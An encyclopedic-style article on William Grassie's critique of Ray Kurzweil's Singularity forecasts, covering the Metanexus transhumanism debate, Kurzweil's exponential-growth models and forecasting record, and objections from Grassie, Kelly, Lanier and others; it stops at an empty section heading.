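# William Grassie's critique of Ray Kurzweil's Singularity

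## Grassie, his essay and the debate it joined

"Millennialism at the Singularity", an essay by the American scholar of religion William Grassie, criticizes the forecasts of Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, argues that technology improves exponentially and will bring superhuman intelligence by the middle of this century. Grassie objects that exponential trends have limits. He also thinks the hopes Kurzweil bases on them look much like religious hopes for the end of time. The essay appeared online, apparently in 2009, and again in 2011 as the last chapter of a book that Grassie co-edited.

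### The terms of the dispute

The Singularity is Kurzweil's name for a future period of technological change so fast and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. The word comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a function breaks down, usually because its value approaches infinity. In Kurzweil's case, according to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), the function is the rate of progress. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge had already used the word in a 1993 talk about the creation of superhuman intelligence. Kurzweil set the date at 2045 and has not changed it. The New Republic's *The Prophet* traces the forecast to his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* and quotes the sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*: "We will extend our minds many millions-fold by 2045."

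A mind extended that far would be a superintelligence, a machine or machine-enhanced intelligence far beyond any human's. Kurzweil expects people to merge with the machines they build, so the superintelligence he predicts for 2045 would be partly human.

Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to overcome the biological limits of body and mind. In *Transhumanism as a Secularist Faith* (2012), Hava Tirosh-Samuelson, a historian of Judaism at Arizona State University, separates two strands. One aims to enhance people now, with drugs, gene therapy or implants, and she considers it straightforwardly secular. The other expects people to upload their minds into computers and so escape death. She finds that strand full of religious themes, and Kurzweil is her leading example of it. The distinction matters for judging Grassie's critique, because refuting Kurzweil's timetable,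 with its date of 2045, would not weaken the case of someone who only wants better treatments for ageing.

In the study of religion, millennialism is the expectation of an imminent, total and collective transformation of life on earth into a perfected age. The name refers to the thousand-year reign of Christ in the Book of Revelation, but scholars apply it well beyond Christianity. The historian Frederic Baumgartner, cited in an essay from the Social Science Research Council, defines it by the belief in a coming fundamental transformation of society. Eschatology is the broader term for any doctrine about the end of history and the final destiny of humanity, including doctrines that place the end thousands of years away.

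### Grassie and the Metanexus Institute

Grassie earned his doctorate in comparative religion at Temple University in 1994 and taught there in a programme on intellectual heritage. In 1997 or 1998 (accounts differ) he founded a centre in Philadelphia that took the name Metanexus in 2000. The Metanexus Institute aimed to promote exchange between the sciences, philosophy and religion, and worked closely with the John Templeton Foundation, a large funder of such work. It later turned toward Big History, which tells the story of the universe, life and human society as a single narrative. Grassie also turned to Big History, and in 2018 he published *Applied Big History*, a guide for readers including entrepreneurs and investors.

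Kurzweil works on a similar scale. His 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* starts from the first living cells and treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution. So Grassie is unlikely to have objected to the scope of the story. He disputed the extrapolation at the end of it.

Grassie, a religious thinker, was fairly relaxed about human change but deeply sceptical about forecasts of it, and he was not defending a fixed human nature against the engineers. In a talk on transhumanism at Yale in September 2011, separate from the essay, he told an audience of 20, "We are already living in a post-human world," as Yale Daily News reported in *Grassie talks transhumanism* (2011). He argued that nobody can foresee the next step in human evolution, because the pressures that shape it include everything from the climate to the global economy and nobody controls them all. He added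 that people should still invest in the future and in a vision guided by a deity.

### The exchange of 2008 and 2009

Metanexus had paid for criticism of transhumanism before Grassie wrote any of his own. In 2006 the institute gave Arizona State University a grant to study the subject, and Tirosh-Samuelson ran the project. She describes the project in Metanexus' *Engaging Transhumanism*. In the first year, the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby argued against the transhumanists that a long evolutionary past has largely fixed the architecture of the human mind. The second year's lectures covered culture and politics. A workshop followed on April 24 and 25, 2008. That June, Metanexus published five of the workshop's papers in its online journal, the *Global Spiral*, with Tirosh-Samuelson as guest editor.

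The five authors came at the subject from quite different directions:

- Don Ihde, a philosopher of technology, treated transhumanism as a kind of fantasy sustained by "idols", a term he took from Francis Bacon. One of them was the idol of prediction.
- Jean-Pierre Dupuy, a philosopher, argued that cybernetics, the mid-century science of control and communication in animals and machines, had turned against humanism, and that the dream of redesigning people ends by making humanity obsolete.
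- Katherine Hayles, a literary critic, complained that transhumanists strip technology of its social and economic setting. She also remarked on their preoccupation with the Singularity as a radical break.
- Andrew Pickering, a sociologist of science, compared them with the British cyberneticians of the 1950s and 1960s and found them short of imagination.
- Ted Peters, a Lutheran theologian, thought them naive about the human talent for turning good things to evil ends. He also held that only God could bring about the transformation they expected from technology.

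Metanexus' *Humans Plus or Minus*, the editors' introduction to the later book, calls this issue "uniformly critical". That is a little unfair to Hayles, who thought the transhumanists were asking a valuable question about where humans and their tools are heading together. Still, the issue included no advocates of transhumanism, and one blogger, in *Transhumanists given opportunity to …* (2009), regretted that no self-described transhumanist had taken part. The papers spread widely online, and some transhumanists protested that the critics had misrepresented them.

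Metanexus gave transhumanists their own issue in February 2009, with the designer and transhumanist writer Natasha Vita-More as guest editor. The contents posted at the time by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) include three direct rebuttals: Max More answered Ihde, Russell Blackford answered Peters, and Michael LaTorra answered Pickering. Other contributors made a positive case, including the philosopher Mark Walker, who argued that creating posthumans is risky but staying as we are is riskier, because ordinary humans will soon have the means to wipe themselves out.

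More's reply bears most directly on Kurzweil. More is a philosopher who claims to have coined the modern sense of "transhumanism" some two decades earlier. In Metanexus' *H+: True Transhumanism*, he accused Ihde of attacking people who barely exist. Ihde had named only three people, including Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec, and had cited no specific work by any of them. More wrote that transhumanists want continual improvement, not perfection or paradise, and that they spend a great deal of time worrying about risks, too much in his view.

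Ihde and More also disagreed about forecasting. Ihde had cited a survey of 1,500 predictions about technology made between 1890 and 1940, of which fewer than a third worked out, and he joked that a coin toss would do better. More replied that a coin has two sides whereas a technology can develop in innumerable ways, so a random guess would come true far less than half the time. He is right that the coin is a bad comparison, but that doesn't show that a particular forecast about 2045 is a good one. More did think that Kurzweil's forecasts of specific technological trends had turned out "rather well so far".

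More qualified his denial that transhumanists engage in magical thinking by allowing for "one or two possible exceptions". The exception he described was the Singularitarians, who organise their expectations around the Singularity. He said that some of them may be prone to magical thinking because they imagine greater-than-human intelligence transforming the world almost instantly, though he added that even they take its dangers seriously. He also observed that Kurzweil resists the transhumanist label. More's defence of the movement therefore left the Singularity, which Grassie went on to write about, rather open to criticism.

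### From web essay to book chapter

Neither special issue appears to have carried Grassie's essay. The earliest trace of it is in a round-up of links by the magazine Bookforum, which lists it as a Metanexus piece with the subtitle "Reflections on Metaphors, Meanings, and the Limits of Exponential Logic". The round-up is undated, but it links to a journalist's report from the Singularity Summit in New York. *Ray Kurzweil and David Chalmers to Headline Singularity Summit 2009* (2009), the organisers' press release as reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, announced the conference for October 3 and 4, 2009. The essay was therefore most likely online by that autumn, about eight months after the transhumanists published their views.

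Two years later Metanexus published *H±: Transhumanism and Its Critics*, which Grassie edited with Gregory Hansell and which included his essay. Eva Žáčková, reviewing the book in the Czech journal *Teorie vědy*, places the essay at the end, on pages 249 to 269. The Polish reviewer Kamil Szymański, in *Najgroźniejsza idea na świecie?* (2015), gives its full title, with a changed subtitle that ends "the Limits of Ray Kurzweil's Exponential Logic". In the new title, the subject is Kurzweil's use of exponential reasoning rather than exponential reasoning in general. Neither reviewer compares the two versions, so it is unclear whether Grassie also revised the argument.

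Of the book's sixteen essays, five are the papers from the June 2008 workshop and eight come from the transhumanists' issue. The other three are Grassie's essay, a history of the movement by Tirosh-Samuelson, and "In Defense of Posthuman Dignity" by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom's essay is a 2005 reply to Francis Fukuyama, the political scientist who had called transhumanism the world's most dangerous idea.

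The editors, Hansell and Grassie, partly reversed the order of the original debate. After the historical chapter, the advocates' chapters come first. Three exchanges follow, each consisting of a critique and then a reply, such as More's reply to Ihde. The final part contains only chapters by Hayles, Dupuy and Grassie, with no replies. Grassie's chapter, the last in the book, is the only one with Kurzweil's name in its title. Kurzweil wrote nothing for the volume, so readers have to go to his own writings to find out how he might answer Grassie.

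In their introduction, the editors mostly ask moral and political questions. They ask on what basis anyone should judge these technologies if there is no fixed human nature, whether societies should or could limit some of them, and whether religious or Enlightenment values are adequate to the task. They also ask whether transhumanism, or the "bioconservative" opposition to it, might be dangerous as an ideology, whatever becomes of the technology. They ask one factual question: whether the promised sciences are realistic or "just another form of wishful thinking". The editors say the book offers "no final resolution" to these questions.

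They also write that if the pace of change continues and indeed accelerates, humans will soon be a much-transformed species on a much-transformed planet. Most of the moral questions are urgent largely because of that condition, and Grassie's chapter is the one in the book that examines it directly.

### How reviewers received it

Both reviewers liked the book. Žáčková thought the editors had made a coherent whole out of mostly separate publications, and she most valued seeing advocates and opponents argue directly over specific topics. Szymański also praised its polemical character and recommended it to readers already familiar with the subject. He took from it a warning against excessive enthusiasm.

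Žáčková, at least, was less generous to individual chapters. She found Martine Rothblatt's essay on copying minds short on rigour and described the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey's contribution as closer to a publicity piece, since he uses it to invite donations for his research. She sided with LaTorra in the dispute with Pickering, who had reduced transhumanism to uploading minds while admitting that he did not know its literature. She thought the reduction inadequate.

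The two reviewers summarise Grassie's essay without judging it, and their summaries differ in emphasis. Žáčková presents it chiefly as a reading of the Singularity movement as fundamentally religious, expecting a new age in which technology brings something close to immortality. She adds only a sentence on Grassie's doubts about the feasibility of the Singularity and the ideology behind it. Szymański hardly mentions religion. He gives nearly all his space to Grassie's doubts about computing power and to the complexity of living cells, which he takes to be the main objection. The two summaries are compatible, but each covers only half of the essay.

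Žáčková criticizes the opening history most sharply. She says writers on transhumanism keep repeating favourite phrases, seldom arguing for them convincingly, until the phrases become clichés. Her first example is the accelerating pace of technological development, though Kurzweil, at least, had argued for it at length.

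## Kurzweil's case for accelerating returns

Kurzweil thinks most people misjudge the future because they expect the coming decades to bring as much change as the last few. Any short stretch of an exponential curve looks like a straight line, so recent experience is a poor guide to what comes next. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) tells of a man who stays home to keep lily pads from taking over his lake. The pads double every few days. After months of watching, he sees that they cover less than 1% of the water and decides it is safe to leave. When he comes back a few weeks later, the pads have covered the lake, which took only seven doublings, and the fish are dead.

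Lily pads stop spreading once they cover the lake. Kurzweil uses the law of accelerating returns to argue that technology won't soon reach a similar limit.

### Feedback, money and paradigms

In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil argues that an evolutionary process uses the products of each stage to build the next, so each stage tends to come faster than the last. Engineers, for example, use existing computers to design new ones. He thinks biological evolution sped up in the same way once DNA gave living things a way to record the results of evolutionary experiments. The first cells took billions of years to emerge, *Homo sapiens* only hundreds of thousands, and the World Wide Web less than a decade. The 2005 book supports this with fifteen lists of milestones, from sources including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan. On logarithmic scales, the gaps between milestones shrink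 along a roughly straight line.

Kurzweil divides this history into six epochs. Information resides first in atoms and molecules, then in DNA, brains, and the designs of human technology, in that order. In the fifth epoch, which begins with the Singularity, human intelligence merges with its technology. In the sixth, intelligence spreads from Earth and reorganises the matter of the universe for computation. The last two epochs are forecasts, although Kurzweil treats all six as one continuous process.

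Investment adds to the feedback, because people spend more on improving a technology as it becomes more cost-effective. The computer industry grew from a handful of projects in the 1940s to more than a trillion dollars in annual revenue by 2005, with correspondingly large research budgets. Kurzweil concludes that the rate of exponential growth itself grows exponentially, which he calls double exponential growth.

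Kurzweil uses "paradigm" to mean a particular method of solving a problem. He concedes that each paradigm follows an S-curve, with growth that starts slowly, speeds up, then levels off as the method exhausts its potential. But the levelling off puts pressure on researchers to find another method, and a new S-curve starts where the old one flattens. By his count, computing has gone through five paradigms: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, describes only the fifth. In 2001 he expected it to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over, perhaps made from carbon nanotubes.

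Kurzweil's evidence is a chart of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, showing how much computing speed $1,000 bought. That speed doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and about every year by 2001. The trend continued without interruption as computing methods changed.

Kurzweil anticipates the objection that exponential growth ends when resources run out, as it does when rabbits reach a new continent. He replies that a technology draws on its own accumulated order and on the variety of its environment, including human ingenuity and changing markets, and that neither is about to run out. Physics limits how much computation matter and energy can support. In 2001 he thought that nobody would come near this limit this century, but in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) expected computing to reach it late in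 the century, still well after 2045.

Kurzweil's case depends most on his claim about paradigms. Without it, the chart shows only five S-curves that happened to join up. His critics dispute that a sixth must arrive on time.

### The mathematics

The 2001 essay includes a small model of computing. It is useful mainly because it shows exactly what Kurzweil has to assume. V is the power of computing, in calculations per second per unit of cost. W is the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers, and t is time. He assumes that:

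V = C₁ × W

W = C₂ × ∫ V dt, added up from time 0 to time t

C₁ and C₂ are constants. The first equation makes computing power proportional to knowledge. The second makes knowledge accumulate in proportion to the computing power available at each moment. Put the first into the second, and knowledge grows at the rate C₁C₂W, in proportion to how much of it there already is, like money earning compound interest. The solution is ordinary exponential growth:

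W = W₀ × e^(kt)

Here W₀ is the starting stock of knowledge, e is 2.718…, and k is C₁C₂. V follows the same curve, which Kurzweil writes as V = Ca × Cb^(Cc × t), where Ca sets the starting level and Cb and Cc together set the growth rate.

Now add money. Let N be spending on computation, growing exponentially at a rate g, so that N = e^(gt). (Kurzweil writes C₄^(C₅ × t), which is the same thing in other constants.) Knowledge now accumulates in proportion to N × V, the total amount of computing. Its growth rate is no longer the constant k but k × e^(gt), which rises exponentially. Solving this gives:

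W = W₀ × e^((k/g) × (e^(gt) − 1))

This is a double exponential, because the exponent itself grows exponentially. Kurzweil's essay instead arrives at V = Ca × (Cb^(Cc × t))^(Cd × t), where Cd is another constant. Multiplying out the exponents leaves t only as t², so the growth rate rises by a fixed amount each year, not by a fixed factor. This algebra mistake doesn't harm his argument, because his assumptions do yield a double exponential.

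Kurzweil calls the first equation conservative because innovations often multiply one another's effects. But his exponential result depends on that equation as well as on the feedback between knowledge and computing power. If each addition to knowledge increased computing power by less than the one before, so that computing power (V) grew only as the square root of knowledge (W), then with constant spending, computing power would grow linearly despite the feedback.

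Kurzweil also fits a curve to his historical data. For a year Y, the calculations per second that $1,000 buys are:

10^(6 × 3.4^((Y − 1900)/100) − 11)

The 6 and the 11 set the level in 1900, and the inner term grows by a factor of 3.4 each century. This formula is a double exponential, with a doubling time of about four years in 1900, fourteen months in 2000 and eleven months in 2023.

### Twenty thousand years of progress

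Kurzweil's best-known number uses a slower measure than the price of computing. He estimates that the overall rate of technical progress, which he also calls the paradigm-shift rate, doubles every decade. Take the rate in 2000 as one year of progress per year, and credit each decade with the rate it reaches at its end. The first decade of the century then contributes 20 years of progress, the second 40, and the tenth 10,240:

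10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years

The same method yields his claim that a century of progress would take only 25 years, since 20 + 40 + 40 = 100. Its estimates are high, because crediting each decade with its starting rate instead halves the total to 10,230 years of progress, and letting the rate rise smoothly gives about 14,800.

The comparison with the previous century is more robust. Ten doublings multiply the rate of progress by 1,024, so the twenty-first century brings roughly a thousand times as much progress as the twentieth, however one counts. All of this assumes that progress has a measurable rate, but a year of progress is much harder to define than a calculation per second.

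### From cheap computing to 2045

To extend his argument from computers to minds, Kurzweil first estimates the brain's computing capacity. He multiplies 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which comes to 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. His 2001 curve projected that $1,000 would buy that much computing around 2023. One strength of his approach is that the forecast tolerates large errors in this estimate. With computing power doubling about every year, an error of a factor of 100 moves the date by about six years.

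Kurzweil acknowledges that hardware alone doesn't produce intelligence. In both the essay and the 2005 book, he looked mainly to the brain for the "software of intelligence." He believed that the resolution of brain scanning was doubling every year and that scientists would understand all the brain's regions within two decades. He expected software models of human intelligence to follow by the mid-2020s and a computer to pass the Turing test by the end of that decade. In that test, judges exchange text messages with a machine and with people and try to tell which is which.

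The essay mentions another route, training massively parallel neural networks to read the world's literature. Kurzweil found this less compelling than copying the brain, but it is much closer to how today's language models learned.

Kurzweil needs further premises for what happens after 2029. A machine at the human level would have advantages over people, such as perfect recall and the ability to copy a skill to other machines in seconds. It could also improve its own design, and each improvement would speed up the next. If the Singularity is to change people themselves, they must also merge with these machines. In 2005 he expected billions of microscopic robots in the brain's capillaries to make the connection.

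The date itself comes from a hardware calculation. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a reconstruction by a research group that studies AI forecasts, goes through it step by step:

- In the early 2030s, $1,000 buys about 10¹⁷ calculations per second. With the world spending $1 trillion a year on computing, each year's production adds between 10²⁶ and 10²⁹.
- All living human brains together manage about 10²⁶, so by then a single year's new hardware at least matches humanity.
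- By the mid-2040s, $1,000 buys 10²⁶, and a year's production has a billion times the capacity of all human brains today. Kurzweil considers this a profound enough expansion of intelligence to call it the Singularity.

AI Impacts asks why a billion should be the threshold. If machines matching all of humanity every year would not transform human life in the early 2030s, it is unclear why machines would do so in the mid-2040s. The group also complains that Kurzweil argues brain science is advancing fast but does not compare its progress with that of hardware, so he has not shown that the software would be ready in time. Both complaints weaken the case for 2045 specifically more than the case for a large change around the middle of the century.

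### Same dates, slower doubling

Kurzweil keeps both dates in his 2024 sequel, *The Singularity is Nearer*. He still expects a machine to pass the Turing test by 2029, under strict rules he agreed to for a bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor. Passing it would bring humanity into the fifth epoch. In the 2030s people would begin connecting their brains to computers in the cloud, and the Singularity would follow around 2045. The New Republic described the book as more a progress report than a sequel.

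Other forecasters have moved towards Kurzweil's date of 2029 for human-level AI. A 2018 survey of experts gave a date around 2060. By May 2022 the estimate on the forecasting website Metaculus matched his, and it later fell as low as 2026, which he notes left him "technically in the slow-timelines camp".

In 2001 Kurzweil applied the law of accelerating returns to all of technology. By 2010 he had restricted it to information technologies, and he dismissed critics who asked why razors had not reached eight blades. The narrower law is easier to defend, but it covers medicine and manufacturing only if they become information technologies, as Kurzweil thinks medicine already has.

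Kurzweil has also, less conspicuously, changed his estimate of how fast hardware improves. He now reports that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005, and that the amount doubles about every sixteen months. In 2001 and 2005 he said that it doubled every year and that the doubling was speeding up. His 2001 curve implies a gain of roughly 220,000 times between 2005 and 2023. His latest figures still show very fast exponential growth in computing, but they do not show the second exponential, in which the growth rate itself rises exponentially.

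The calculation behind 2045 depends on that second exponential. Between the early 2030s and the mid-2040s, the computing that a dollar buys has to grow by a factor of between a million and a billion. Thirteen years of doubling every sixteen months gives less than a thousandfold increase. At that pace, computing would reach the threshold between about 2060 and the early 2070s. Extra spending could not close the gap, since it would have to exceed the output of the world economy. Better algorithms might, but the calculation leaves them out. Kurzweil nevertheless writes that "we have kept on schedule for the Singularity".

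### The forecasting record

Kurzweil's readers often trust him because he has been right before. In the 1980s he predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, and one did in 1997. In 2010 he graded the 147 predictions for 2009 in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He marked 115 as entirely correct, 12 as "essentially correct", 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong. He combined the first two groups to get a success rate of 86%. He counted predictions as essentially correct if they were only a few years from coming true, reasoning that the book made its forecasts by decade.

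Independent graders were much harsher. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) split the same book's forecasts for 2009 into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to rate them. They rated 42% true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false. A second group's figures were 30% and 57%. In 2020 another 34 volunteers rated 105 of his predictions for 2019, and more than half of their ratings were simply "false".

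Much of the gap comes from wording. Kurzweil predicted that personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery, and he counted this as correct because people wore iPods on their sleeves. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* mocks his 2005 forecast that computers would "disappear" by 2010, which he could defend as technically correct because small processors were turning up everywhere. Scores also depend on how graders divide up the text. Armstrong's list counted a forecast of intelligent long-distance roads and the remark that local roads would still be conventional as two predictions. One volunteer marked the first false and the second true, so Kurzweil got half marks for a forecast that failed.

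Even 30% may be a respectable score. Like More in his reply to Ihde, Armstrong notes that the predictions are not yes-or-no questions, and he considers 30% much better than chance. He calls Kurzweil an "acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment". But nobody has established how another well-informed forecaster would have scored.

A commenter on Armstrong's post observed in 2020 that Kurzweil tended to overestimate changes in hardware and biology but did much better on software. Speech recognition and machine translation had arrived, though late, while carbon nanotube chips were still far off. This pattern is more encouraging for his 2029 forecast than for his 2045 one, which depends on rebuilding bodies and brains. *Machines of Loving Grace* reports that Kurzweil said in 2009 that technology would be able to return him to a biological age of forty by 2024. He turned 76 that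 year, and no such treatment had appeared.

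## Whether exponential trends can carry the forecast

Kurzweil reasons that a quantity that has grown exponentially for decades will keep growing that way for a few more, an inference Grassie thinks is unreliable. His objections go well beyond the familiar point that nothing grows forever, and some are much stronger than others.

### Grassie's doubts about computing power

Szymański gives the fullest summary of this part of the essay. Grassie accuses Kurzweil of too much optimism, citing the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter for the view that the Singularity would mix the good with the bad. He then raises five difficulties for a forecast that relies on computing power:

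- Computing power doesn't guarantee knowledge. People can analyse a problem, or hand it to a computer, and still not get a solution.
- Computing power may have a limit, since a computer needs more time and power as more data flows into it.
- People have not become more efficient at writing and using software, although their machines have become faster.
- Computers work logically and the world does not, so a simulation is a model of the world and never a perfect copy.
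- Nothing grows without end, whether a living thing or an economy. Technology has limits too, such as the amount of energy people can produce.

Suppose a program has to try every combination of a set of switches, so that each extra switch doubles the work. A computer a thousand times faster can then handle only about ten more switches in the same time. If hardware improves exponentially, the number of switches it can handle grows only linearly. This matters for intelligence to the extent that thinking is exhaustive search, and probably little of it is, given that the brain runs on about 20 watts.

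According to Szymański, Grassie's main objection is the complexity of the living cell. The human body has some ten trillion cells, each with 20,000 different proteins and, in this account, 70,000 genes. (The gene count is too high, since humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, but the argument doesn't depend on it.) Grassie grants that the best computers can simulate 100 billion neurons, about as many as a brain has, but he argues that the brain is more than its neurons because it also produces intelligence and creativity. He considers it almost impossible to reproduce the whole system so that it works like a biological human being.

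In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) had already answered a similar objection by arguing that the brain's design is about a billion times simpler than the brain itself. The genome contains the design, and by his estimate it compresses to between 30 and 100 million bytes. But a genome works only inside a living cell, which supplies the chemistry that turns genes into proteins and proteins into tissue. Anyone who wants to run the design on a computer must simulate that chemistry too, or find out which parts of it don't matter for thought. Kurzweil forecasts both copies of people and intelligent machines. Grassie's objection is much stronger against the first forecast, because an intelligent machine need not resemble a cell.

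In his 2011 talk at Yale, Grassie said that after a century of exponential growth "there must eventually be a limit", as the Yale Daily News reported. He also suggested that complexity and the speed of human thought restrict what people can know about technology. He called it misguided to regard cells as machines, and thought computers might reach a limit of knowledge in modeling cells.

The talk's claim that nobody can foresee human evolution is hard to reconcile with the claim about limits. If the future is that unpredictable, a sceptic can't say when growth will stop either. In the Metanexus debate, More had already objected that someone who distrusted all forecasts would never cross a road or save money.

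### What early growth shows about the ceiling

The usual formula for an S-curve makes Grassie's point about limits more exact:

x(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Here x is the growing quantity, K is its ceiling, t₀ is the date at which it reaches half the ceiling, and r is its initial growth rate. Differentiating and then dividing by x gives the proportional growth rate:

(1/x) × dx/dt = r × (1 − x/K)

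A technology following an S-curve still grows at 99% of its initial rate when it reaches 1% of its ceiling, at 90% when it reaches 10%, and at half when it reaches 50%. Data on computers scatter by much more than 1%, so an early observer can't tell an S-curve from a pure exponential, let alone estimate where the ceiling is.

The slowdown then comes fairly quickly. Going from 1% of the ceiling to 50% takes ln(99)/r, or about 6.6 of the original doubling times, which is a little under nine years for computing that doubles every sixteen months. Kurzweil tells the story of the lily pads to warn people who underestimate growth, but someone who had measured only the pads' growth rate would have been just as surprised when they stopped growing.

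Past growth alone therefore cannot support the forecast. Nor can a critic refute it by knowing only that the ceiling, K, is finite, because K could have any value. Kurzweil accepts that there is a ceiling. In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson credits him with knowing that every exponential is an S-curve in disguise. Aaronson doubts whether the trends will continue all the way to the physical limits. He allows that people may have superintelligent AI and uploaded minds a century from now, but he thinks it less likely than many technology enthusiasts suppose.

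A longer record doesn't remove the difficulty. *singularity as phase transition* (2011) examined six sets of technology data, five of them reaching back to the nineteenth century. In all six the statistics ruled out plain exponential growth but not growth whose doubling time keeps shrinking. That is good news for Kurzweil's claim that growth has been speeding up. More often than not, however, a hyperbola fit the data better than his double exponential did. A simple hyperbola has the form

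x(t) = C / (T − t)

where C is a constant, and it reaches infinity at the date T. No physical quantity can do that, so the growth must break down before T, however well the curve fits the past.

Some criticisms of Kurzweil's extrapolation are mistaken. The historian Michael Bess, in *Appendix L*, starts from Kurzweil's estimate that the twentieth century's achievements amount to twenty years of progress at the rate of 2000. He then describes progress as doubling in fourteen years, again in seven, "and so on", and says that the reasoning soon becomes absurd. If each interval were half the previous one, the intervals would total 28 years, and progress would indeed become infinite. But Kurzweil assumes that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so successive blocks of twenty years' progress at the 2000 rate take about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years. The intervals shrink more and more slowly,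 and progress never becomes infinite.

### The energy needed for 2045

Grassie's remark about energy allows a rough test of where the ceiling might be. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Ordinary computers erase bits constantly. In Kurzweil's calculation for 2045, $1,000 buys 10²⁶ calculations per second. If each calculation erased just one bit, that $1,000 machine would need at least

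10²⁶ × 3 × 10⁻²¹ = 300,000 watts

which is roughly what 250 American homes use on average. Kurzweil also has the world buying $1 trillion of computing a year, or a billion such machines. Together they would need 3 × 10¹⁴ watts, about fifteen times the power humanity now gets from all sources. Real chips use thousands of times Landauer's minimum, so conventional computing would run out of energy long before it reached Kurzweil's threshold.

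*Responses to contrarianism in AI*, a web page of answers to sceptics, replies to the energy objection by conceding that exponential trends reach a ceiling, but arguing that each computation needs so little matter and energy that machines can first become trillions of trillions of times more powerful than biological intelligence. The reply relies partly on reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits and so is not subject to Landauer's minimum. Physics allows this, but engineers have built reversible circuits only on a small scale. Kurzweil's date would require this experimental technique to take over most of the world's computing in under twenty years.

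The energy problem counts against the billionfold expansion of intelligence that Kurzweil uses to date the Singularity. Superintelligence needs far less computing than that, so the problem does not rule out machines far more intelligent than people by that date, or sooner.

### Kelly on the steep part of the curve

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of Wired magazine, accepts that technology is accelerating. In *The Singularity Is Always Near*, an essay on The Technium that he wrote in 2006 and reposted two decades later, he denies that the acceleration leads up to any particular date. An exponential multiplies by the same factor in each equal period, so every stretch of it has the same shape. On an ordinary graph, it seems to shoot upwards at the latest date shown. If the graph is extended by ten years, the part that looked steep flattens out and the curve seems to shoot upwards at the new end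 date instead.

Kelly also discusses Kurzweil's chart of the shrinking gaps between major events in the history of life and technology. When the blogger Kevin Drum extended the chart's straight line to the present, the Singularity seemed to be happening already. Kelly remarks that someone drawing the chart in 1800 would have concluded that it was happening then.

Kurzweil replied that Drum's extension was "utterly invalid", because the chart has logarithmic scales on both axes. He would extend a straight line only where the time axis is linear, and only after checking that new paradigms are available and "will not saturate". He also said the Singularity was never meant to be a point of infinite growth. He compares it to a black hole's event horizon, the boundary an outside observer cannot see past.

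He agreed that an exponential curve looks the same at every point, but argued that its effects differ. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later it grew from 10 million to 80 million along an identical curve, and the consequences were far greater.

This is a good answer to Kelly, because a smooth trend can cross a level at which it transforms people's lives. But the curve doesn't show where that level is, so Kurzweil has to justify it separately, and AI Impacts found his choice of a billionfold expansion arbitrary. Kurzweil's condition about saturation also concedes much of Grassie's point, since it makes the forecast depend on particular future technologies. Kurzweil has not always kept to his own account of exponentials. The New Republic quotes his 2024 book as saying that humanity is "finally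 getting to the steep part" of a fifty-year trend.

Kelly also questioned whether machines could design better machines. A mind might be clever enough to copy itself but not to build something cleverer. A chimpanzee is far cleverer than an ant and still can't make anything cleverer than a chimpanzee. People assume that humans can make something cleverer than themselves, but nobody had shown it. Kurzweil answered that chimpanzees lack the means to create technology, partly because of how their thumbs pivot, whereas humans were already modelling parts of their own brains. The twenty years he allowed for modelling the rest ended in 2026, and by then language models had become capable of a wide range of tasks by learning from text.

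### Lanier on trends that hold while forecasts fail

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist known for his early work on virtual reality, makes a broader attack in *Postscript Re* (2000), where he asks whether Kurzweil chose the points that fit his curves. He says a pessimist could start with Sputnik, continue through Apollo and the space shuttle to the failed Mars missions of the 1990s, and claim to prove that space exploration was winding down. Lanier doesn't believe this forecast, but he thinks Kurzweil uses much the same method.

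Grassie also thinks that exponential processes in evolution are usually local and bounded. Dinosaurs probably grew larger at an increasing rate as they competed over size, and extrapolating that trend might have led to absurd predictions about the size of their descendants. After the dinosaurs died out, other kinds of competition replaced the race for size. Kurzweil, by contrast, assumes that when one technological paradigm runs out, another continues the same trend.

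Lanier's most useful example comes from Time magazine, which predicted in 1966 that by 2000 automation would free Americans from working for a living and everyone would receive a stipend of $30,000 to $40,000 a year, in 1966 dollars. According to Lanier, technology and productivity kept growing exponentially, yet people kept working. He suggests several reasons, including population growth, unequal wealth and a work ethic embedded in law and habit. The forecast failed even though the trend reached no limit, because it left out the steps between better technology and a different society. Grassie's argument about limits would not have revealed this fault.

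Kurzweil (2001), in *One Half of an Argument*, replied that one wrong prediction in Time hardly discredits all discussion of trends. That is fair, though Lanier had offered it as an illustration. Kurzweil was more persuasive on software. Lanier had written that computers were getting faster without computer science improving at the same pace, and Kurzweil answered with the example of speech recognition. In 1985, $5,000 bought a program that knew 1,000 words, needed three hours of training and couldn't follow continuous speech. By 2001, a much better one cost $50. He still expected adequate hardware by 2020 but the software only around 2030. However, one product's price is weak evidence of how fast software improves in general.

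### The record so far

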